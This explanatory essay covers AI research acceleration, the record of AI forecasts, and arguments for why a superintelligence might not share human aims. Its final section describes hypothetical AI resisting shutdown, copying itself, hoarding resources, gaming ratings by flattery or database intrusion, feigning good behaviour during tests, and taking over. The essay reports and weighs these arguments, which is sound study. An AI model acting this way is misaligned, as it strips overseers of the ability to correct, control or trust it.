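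In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity using data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of staff and chips as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can easily replace researchers with chips should buy many more chips when their price falls.

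The two estimates are opposite, depending on which measure of computing power matters. If it is the total amount, the elasticity is 2.58, and labour and chips replace each other easily. If it is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity is about zero, and adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments. Better software doesn't help in the second case either, because it makes the experiments and the largest models cheaper by the same proportion, so the experiments stay just as small compared with the models they are supposed to inform.

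The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs. If the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the error would have little effect, but if that factor changed over the decade, it could make both results unreliable.

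Better judgement might make some experiments unnecessary. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures comparing AI with human researchers at making research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

If better decisions save a lot of computing power, AI researchers could partly make up for a shortage of chips, but this comparison doesn't show how much such decisions save. The benefits of some methods may also appear only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that software progress so far has mostly helped large models, which suggests that ideas might stop producing gains if training runs stopped growing.

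In practice the stock of chips won't be fixed either. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling each year, which by Greenblatt's formula makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year, even without AI labour. So the loop could fail the strict test and still contribute to several years of accelerating progress. In that case the supply of chips would determine how fast progress goes, as Erdil expects.

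### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence on whether AI research has started to speed itself up. METR staff worked on it at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

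The main result uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally.

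METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

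AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks. Those benchmarks are also getting too easy for the best models, which makes further progress harder to measure.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement and redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, the stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of software progress and details of bottlenecks, which someone would need to estimate r. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

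METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that a team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic's own numbers are consistent with this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company's public report in August described AI as having sped up its research substantially, but not yet having doubled the pace. A private version of the report gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. These numbers all come from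 Anthropic, so they aren't independent confirmation, but they make it less likely that METR misread the data.

### From 1.9 to 1.7, and then to ten

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 relies on this figure. The estimate follows from METR's numbers, in which progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. The increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which gives 1.72 when added to the original speed of 1.

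The answer changes a lot with the starting figure. With METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives 1.3. The ends of the confidence interval for Anthropic give 1.4 and 2.4, without allowing for error in the 80% figure.

Making all AI progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that better models come partly from software and partly from more training compute, which was still growing at about its old pace. If each used to provide half the progress, software would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the software speedup needed.

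Labour is also only one input to better software. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up, so making software progress two to three times faster requires labour to speed up four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the researchers need to be faster still to keep up the pace. Cotra estimates that labour would have to speed up about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

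Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up in AI research to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times the staff, because more people get in each other's way. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra notes is close to the tenfold figure.

The amount of code gives a lower estimate. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else, in which case the researcher's output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

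That estimate barely changes if researchers now spend more or less of their time on code. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend more time coding, so part of the eightfold rise comes from those extra hours and AI's help per hour must be smaller. If code is a poor substitute, they will spend less time on it, so AI must be making coding much faster, which frees time for other work.

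Kwa's main worry is that AI pads code, making it longer without getting more done. In a METR trial, developers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for comparable jobs. Kwa estimates that AI makes a researcher about 2.5 times as fast, far below Cotra's figure of ten. Some of the difference may be real progress between spring and October, and some comes from Kwa's assumption that AI helps only with code, but these seem unlikely to explain all of it.

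### Tadepalli's second thoughts

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely agreed with METR's report. Less than three weeks later, he had changed his mind about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

Tadepalli starts with experimental compute, since METR ruled out faster growth only in *training* compute. If experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model would predict progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks something like this is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers suddenly became much more productive would be crazy not to give them more chips. He expects experimental compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI labour does.

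METR may have had an answer to this in the evidence that Anthropic redacted. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers worth more, AI may deserve some credit for them. But that doesn't support the case for a runaway on a fixed stock of chips, because a company in that situation wouldn't have the extra chips.

Tadepalli also doubts the reported twelvefold speed-up. The figure comes from informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's office chat service, in which staff answered with emoji. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence, with good reason. In a trial it ran in early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers 20% slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The programmers thought the tools had helped, and their estimates were off by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026). When Anthropic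 cited a staff survey in its February risk report, METR (2026) replied that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

AI is far better now than it was in that trial, so the trial doesn't show that it still slows people down. But people can easily remember the afternoon when AI did a week's work and forget the ordinary days. Tadepalli admits doing this himself. He wrote his explainer in eight hours instead of a full working week, and could have reported a fivefold speed-up that didn't apply to the rest of his work.

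He then tests a sevenfold speed-up, which his explainer had found would be enough for AI to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, a company whose researchers were seven times as fast would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute, or fire 98% of its researchers, than give up its best AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would disagree with both comparisons. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely in the spring.

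OpenAI has asked its researchers this sort of question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. By Greenblatt's formula, a team with 30% less computing power would do research at 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its former speed. Researchers would have to work about 1.3 times as fast to make up for that. The headcount answer gives a similar figure. On these numbers, AI labour would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

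This is Tadepalli's best argument, because people probably judge a concrete trade better than an abstract multiple. But the survey question compares new AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be with no AI, the total speed-up would be about two. This matters less for explaining the recent acceleration, because METR also compared the past year with a period when researchers already had some help from AI. Another weakness is that the survey covered OpenAI, and Anthropic may get more out of its models. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be higher than 1.3, but not by much.

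Tadepalli's last and weakest objection is based on Google DeepMind's recent progress. In the spring its best public model was far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Tadepalli, like many others, no longer considered it a serious competitor. By November its Gemini 4 models were close to the top. If having the best internal AI now determined who makes the fastest progress, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. DeepMind's results on research automation also look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. But Tadepalli admits that public models are a poor guide to what companies have in-house. A company that is behind can also learn from what the leaders have already shown to work.

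If AI accounts for half of the acceleration instead of 80%, METR's figure of 1.9 implies that AI has made progress 1.45 times as fast, and the all-developer figure of 1.4 implies 1.2 times. A range of 1.2 to 1.7 seems easier to defend than Tadepalli's 1.1 or a full doubling. Even 1.2 would have been remarkable two years ago, but it would mean that the feedback loop is much weaker than the AI Futures Project now assumes.

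### Uneven progress and missing numbers

AI is much better at some parts of research than at others. Cunningham and colleagues note that, in tests published by Anthropic and OpenAI, models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. They also show how such gaps can limit progress. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the computing power needed for that step to zero, training would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the other step. They expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which research speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI learns to do the part that limits it. While a spurt lasted, it would look much like the start of a runaway acceleration.

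The share of a company's research budget spent on running AI should also show how much the research depends on AI, because a company that spends sensibly puts money into each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but it hasn't said what the share is.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add only a few per cent, chips are the bottleneck and a loop based on software would soon stall. If it would provide most of the gain from doubling both, Kokotajlo's position would be much stronger. Anthropic could also publish how quickly its experimental compute has grown since October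 2025, which would largely settle Tadepalli's main objection.

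## How well earlier forecasts have done

Forecasters' past record is one of the few guides to how much weight to give a predicted date. People have been predicting human-level AI for more than sixty years, and every date that has passed was too early. Over the past two years, though, most forecasts of what AI would be able to do have underestimated its progress.

### Sixty years of dates

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year the statistician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000. In 1993 the science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said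 he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted since about 1999 that computers will match human intelligence by 2029. He later predicted that the "singularity", when machine intelligence would far exceed ours, would come in 2045.

Simon's forecast was wrong by at least four decades, and Good's was wrong too. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, although his outer limit is still four years away. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 seemed extravagant for most of the time he has held it, but it is now fairly ordinary.

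These failures are a reason to be suspicious of confident early dates, but they don't show that AI forecasts in general come out too early. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so only forecasts whose dates have passed can have failed. A 1965 forecast of 2050 may turn out to be right, but nobody can score it yet.

To test the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to interest people but too far off for many to remember to check. They also found that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions" (quoted in Sarma and colleagues). The medians from the 2023 survey of AI researchers and the 2026 LEAP expert panel also fall in that range, at 24 years ahead, though LEAP's assumed that AGI arrives this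 century.

### Mostly too slow

Short-term forecasts are easier to score. In a survey at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of 2025. Most were enthusiasts who expected human-level AI soon. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
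| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
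| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, though OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench before some of them answered. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory, predicting about half the revenue that the companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was.

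LEAP's experts were further off. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than forecast. However, the section had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, compared with the roughly two that experts expected for 2026. One reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them.

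Forecasts about mathematics have done worst. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one, and by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a famous problem by the end of 2027.

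Ten years earlier, 352 researchers had estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). They expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing passable ones in late 2022. They expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals around 2060, which was more than thirty years too late. But they expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, and robots still can't. Researchers seem to have underestimated progress on work with text and symbols and overestimated it on physical work. This matters for the survey dates because high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires both kinds of work.

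### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2024 Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. When that date came, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models available, could finish about half of software tasks that take a person five hours. It could not have replaced a good programmer, let alone the best human in every field.

Most company leaders' forecasts have been off by less. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. If that held over longer periods, which nobody has shown, a prediction of AGI in three years would mean AGI in three to nine years.

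The scenario *AI 2027* is the most thoroughly graded of the fast forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as it predicted, though results varied widely between measures. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

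Measured by METR's time horizons, AI was moving at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace of the scenario's published curve, which contained an error. The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first. A plain average over all the predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

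At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months between its publication and the start of 2027 would take 32 months, and the takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The July revision to about 75% would make those dates earlier. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%. By then they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, so part of the improvement may come from the change in which predictions they counted.

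They also listed things the scenario got wrong. It had the Chinese government merging the country's leading AI projects in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. They suspect they chose a poor survey to measure this, since AI seems much more prominent than a year ago.

These grades cover only the early part of the scenario. None of the measures graded so far tests the scenario's most contested claim, that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within 2027.

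### The argument over the *AI 2027* model

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model that *AI 2027* used to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. Among other things, it criticized a curve for time horizons that received a little under half of the weight in the model. The curve started at 15 minutes, measured at 80% success, and took 4.5 months to double the first time. Each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

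The doublings therefore take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.6, and so on. Their total never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity in early 2029. It would do so from any starting point, even if AI in 2025 could manage only a billionth of a second of human work.

titotal also showed that very different curves fit the same data. The table below makes the same point with three simple curves that start at 15 minutes in April 2025. It leaves out the extra speed that the model assumed from AI helping with research.

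| Assumed growth | April 2026 | January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 49 minutes | 22 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 1.6 hours | 256 hours |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 1.9 hours | Infinite |

After a year, the last two curves are about 20 minutes apart, far less than the measurement error. By January 2029, one gives about six working weeks and the other has no limit. Todd reports that the real figure reached three hours in April 2026, higher than any of the three curves, although METR had changed its set of tasks by then. The seven-month curve looks too slow, but we can't tell from this result whether growth is accelerating or has settled at a faster steady rate.

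Another complaint was that the model gave implausible results when run backwards. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* attributes this largely to a bug, and reports that the accelerating curve fitted the past much better after the fix. The forecasters admitted that this was luck, since they hadn't checked before publishing.

They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Together, the corrections, including a few of their own, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The bug that titotal found accounted for nine months of the shift in the median.

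The forecasters still defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. Their argument that AI must eventually reach an infinite time horizon is a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it isn't evidence that the acceleration began in 2025 or that 10% is the right number.

titotal and Lifland disagreed most about what such a model is for. titotal thinks people shouldn't base important decisions on a model without strong theory or evidence behind it, and recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that many decisions depend on an assumption about when AGI will arrive, with or without a model. Law school costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career, so someone who enrols without thinking about AI is in effect betting that AGI is far away. He thinks a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone.

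Both points seem right, and Lifland's own forecast in April 2025 is a good example of combining them. The two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028, but he chose 2030 because the model might be wrong in ways nobody had noticed, and two months later titotal found some such errors.

### Why good scores don't confirm a date

No superintelligence has ever arrived, so no forecaster has a record of predicting one. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone can be good at precise, short-term questions, such as next year's test scores, and poor at vague, long-term ones.

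Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 measures about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI explains that people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean, as Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil do.

A test result can help you choose between two views of when superintelligence will arrive only if the views gave that result different odds. Suppose you consider two views equally likely, one with superintelligence in 2030 and the other in 2050, and both give AI a 70% chance of passing some test this year. If AI passes, the two views are still equally likely. AI revenue may be more helpful, because people who expect a long wait usually doubt that AI will soon be very useful. So far, revenue has grown faster than even the enthusiasts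 predicted.

The question being forecast also changes. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Since then, the project has assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible. A forecaster who had been allowing for a slowdown would now give an earlier date without having learned anything new about AI.

Forecasters also influence one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. Kokotajlo estimated that one measure of AI's help with coding doubles every five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought it grew more slowly than the survey data implied. Lifland says he moved his forecast earlier in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people whose forecasts were earlier. He had once applied a discount for this, reasoning that people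 who expect AI soon are more likely to work on AI safety. If everyone in such a group shares a mistaken assumption, their forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction.

Forecasts can affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry adopted it as a target, and companies worked to meet it. Similarly, forecasts of early AGI attract money and talent, which may bring the date forward. They may also lead governments to slow AI development.

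### Changing dates

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates for AGI that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given over the years. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures are approximate and are based on the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues announced that month.

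| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

In November 2026 they and their colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028, so the dates moved earlier again.

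Some of the apparent shifts in forecasts came from how the press reported them. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his prediction from 2027, but they were comparing the year he had earlier considered most likely with his new median. His median had moved by less than three years.

Sarma and colleagues call the shift to later dates in 2025 a healthy sign that forecasters respond to evidence. That is often true, but if a forecaster's probabilities are sound, nobody should be able to predict which way they will move next, because the forecaster would already have made any change they could foresee. Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. The rule applies strictly to probabilities, not medians, but such a run suggests that he reacted too little each time. Kokotajlo's median moved later several times in a row during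 2025. Some of that is natural, because each year without AGI rules out the earliest dates, but his median moved more than three years later in a single year.

We can also test the size of the changes. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the squares of all later changes should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the answer is known. In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave AGI a 27% chance of arriving by 2028, so the expected total is about 0.20. A jump from 27% to 50% would add about 0.05. One such jump is compatible with good calibration, but a forecaster who kept jumping that far up and down would soon exceed the expected total.

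The November revision is harder to judge. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model, which had put the chance of so much acceleration below 4%, was wrong, and they began looking for the fault. They also calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Nine months earlier, they had graded overall progress at 65%. If METR's figures are right, the model was badly overconfident. But if AI is responsible for much less of the acceleration, as Tadepalli suspects, the old model was closer to the truth and the forecasters have overreacted.

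Some of the boldest forecasts can soon be checked. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research gave about a 6% chance before METR's report. All the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) during 2027. If none exists by the end of that year, their errors would be closer to one mistake than to several, because they relied so heavily on the same report.

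## Why a superintelligence might not share human aims

The main argument against assuming that a superintelligence would be wise, or that its makers would have given it sensible aims, has four premises. First, intelligence can be combined with almost any aim. Second, almost any aim gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Third, training shapes how a system behaves without determining its aims. Fourth, if a system is far more capable than its makers, they may be unable to correct it once something has gone wrong. The argument doesn't require the system to hate people or be conscious.

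### Intelligence and aims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a mind could combine nearly any level of intelligence with nearly any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. His examples include machines that want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a system could use any amount of that skill to count sand.

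Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. He thinks this seems strange because all the highly intelligent minds we know are human. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the slapstick comedian, seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains were almost the same. An AI could differ from both of them much more than they differed from each other. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

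Some philosophers believe in objective moral truths. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover those truths, as it would discover truths about physics, and then act on them. Bostrom replies that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp moral truths, or could have some other desire that overrides them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent will make it better at losing, but won't make it try to win.

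A better objection is that something can be possible without being likely. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that intelligence and certain goals could still tend to go together in practice. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with more or less arbitrary goals could exist, which also leaves open how often anyone would build one. In 2012, Bostrom thought that a machine with a simple goal like calculating pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. That is less convincing now, because today's language models start out by imitating human writing. The thesis removes one reason to expect a good outcome, but it can't show that a bad one is probable.

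Even if a superintelligence understood what people meant, as people hope it would, it might not share their aims. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example given in September 2026 by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Hinton imagined asking an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could have a better world to live in. But Hinton thinks this understanding makes us safer only if the system's main concern is our well-being, and he says that the main concern of today's systems is to achieve whatever goal they are given.

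### What almost any aim makes useful

In a 2008 conference talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. He said a sufficiently capable one would try to stop people from switching it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, all to play more chess (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*).

Suppose someone is about to unplug the robot, which has time for 10 more games of chess. It could instead use that time to try to stop them, and if it succeeded it would go on to play 1,000 games. If its only goal were to play as many games as possible, it should resist whenever its chance of success was above 1%. The same calculation applies if the goal is to compute digits of pi or run experiments on cancer.

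Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, keeping their present final goals, becoming more intelligent, and gaining better technology and more resources. He compares this to filling in a tax return, which most people do to avoid trouble and hardly anyone does for its own sake. People could get in the way of such an agent by switching it off, changing its goals, or using resources that it could use for something else.

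*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes these tendencies as present "unless explicitly counteracted". In the chess example, the designers could make the robot count any defiance of its owner as a loss of 1,000 games, so that resisting would never be worth it. This works only if the robot really has that aim and applies it in situations nobody foresaw. Omohundro warns that an intelligent system will treat a barrier between it and its goal as another problem to solve.

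Even a modest goal could lead an agent to keep gathering resources. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them and building better instruments to check for mistakes. Each check makes success slightly more certain, so the agent never has a reason to stop gathering resources. But this follows only if the checks use up nothing else the agent cares about. An agent that also cared a little about saving electricity would stop quite soon. Bostrom also accepts that agents with equally powerful rivals may not find it worthwhile to grab resources, and Carlsmith notes that systems that plan only a short way ahead could do less damage.

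The thesis applies best to a system with large, open-ended aims and long plans, which is also the kind of worker AI companies would most like to sell. Hinton thinks that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done".

### What training leaves open

None of this would matter much if developers could write the right aims into a system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers can't, because modern AI is "grown, not crafted" (quoted in Lawfare). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, explains that an automated process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers until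 the system behaves as its developers want. Researchers can sometimes find patterns in these numbers that go with particular inputs or outputs, but nobody can edit the numbers by hand to give the system a chosen goal.

Suppose a company trains a customer-service AI and rewards it when customers give it high ratings. The result could be a system that aims to help customers or one that aims to get high ratings. As long as helping customers is the best way to get high ratings, the two behave identically and earn the same reward, so the training can't favour the first. They behave differently once they find that they can raise their ratings by flattering customers or breaking into the database where the company keeps them. Similarly, if Omohundro's robot aims to increase the number on an internal counter of games won, it can give up chess and change the number directly.

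Evolution offers a precedent. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith finds such comparisons sobering but points to a big difference. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people control much of the process that produces AI.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, thinks both main stages of training create goals nobody chose. In May 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that a model that learns to imitate people will pick up their drive for self-preservation. When developers then reward the model for achieving things, it may also learn intermediate goals they never asked for. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, stress that failures like these can happen even when everyone involved means well.

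Training might still work well enough. Carlsmith thinks developers could plausibly make a lot of progress by selecting very strongly against any power-seeking they observe. They can also limit what a system can do and where they use it. And companies have good reasons not to release a product that might act against them, including lawsuits and regulation.

The behaviour developers observe may not reveal a system's aims. A system that wanted something its developers would object to, and knew that they were testing it, would have a reason to behave well until the test was over. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats it as a precondition of this danger that systems know they are AI and know whether they are in training or in use. Bengio says the most advanced models can already tell when they face a test. But to deceive its developers successfully, a system would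 also have to care about what happens after training, expect some benefit from release, and avoid detection by people looking for deception. Neither Carlsmith nor, it seems, anyone else knows how common that combination would be. The safest version of the premise is that good behaviour in training is compatible with several different aims, some of them bad.

### Having one chance

When a bridge falls down, engineers usually find out why and build the next one better. Hinton says AI is different because people won't get a second chance if it takes over, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on his October interview with the Guardian. Carlsmith compares a misaligned AI with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but a misaligned AI might also be trying to spread, and might be smarter than the people trying to contain it.

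One counterargument is that people will first have plenty of practice with weaker systems. Carlsmith expects failures of increasing severity, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure, and thinks people may well contain them and tighten the rules afterwards. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several well-known accidents, and scientists have largely left human cloning alone. An AI system would also find it hard to gain power, because a chip factory costs billions of dollars, some research needs laboratories and workers, and defenders will have AI of their own.

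Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's case is weakest on how powerful a superintelligence would be. It accepts that AI will give people new abilities, but says the pair greatly exaggerate how much power superhuman intelligence would bring and underestimate how easily humans could stay in control.

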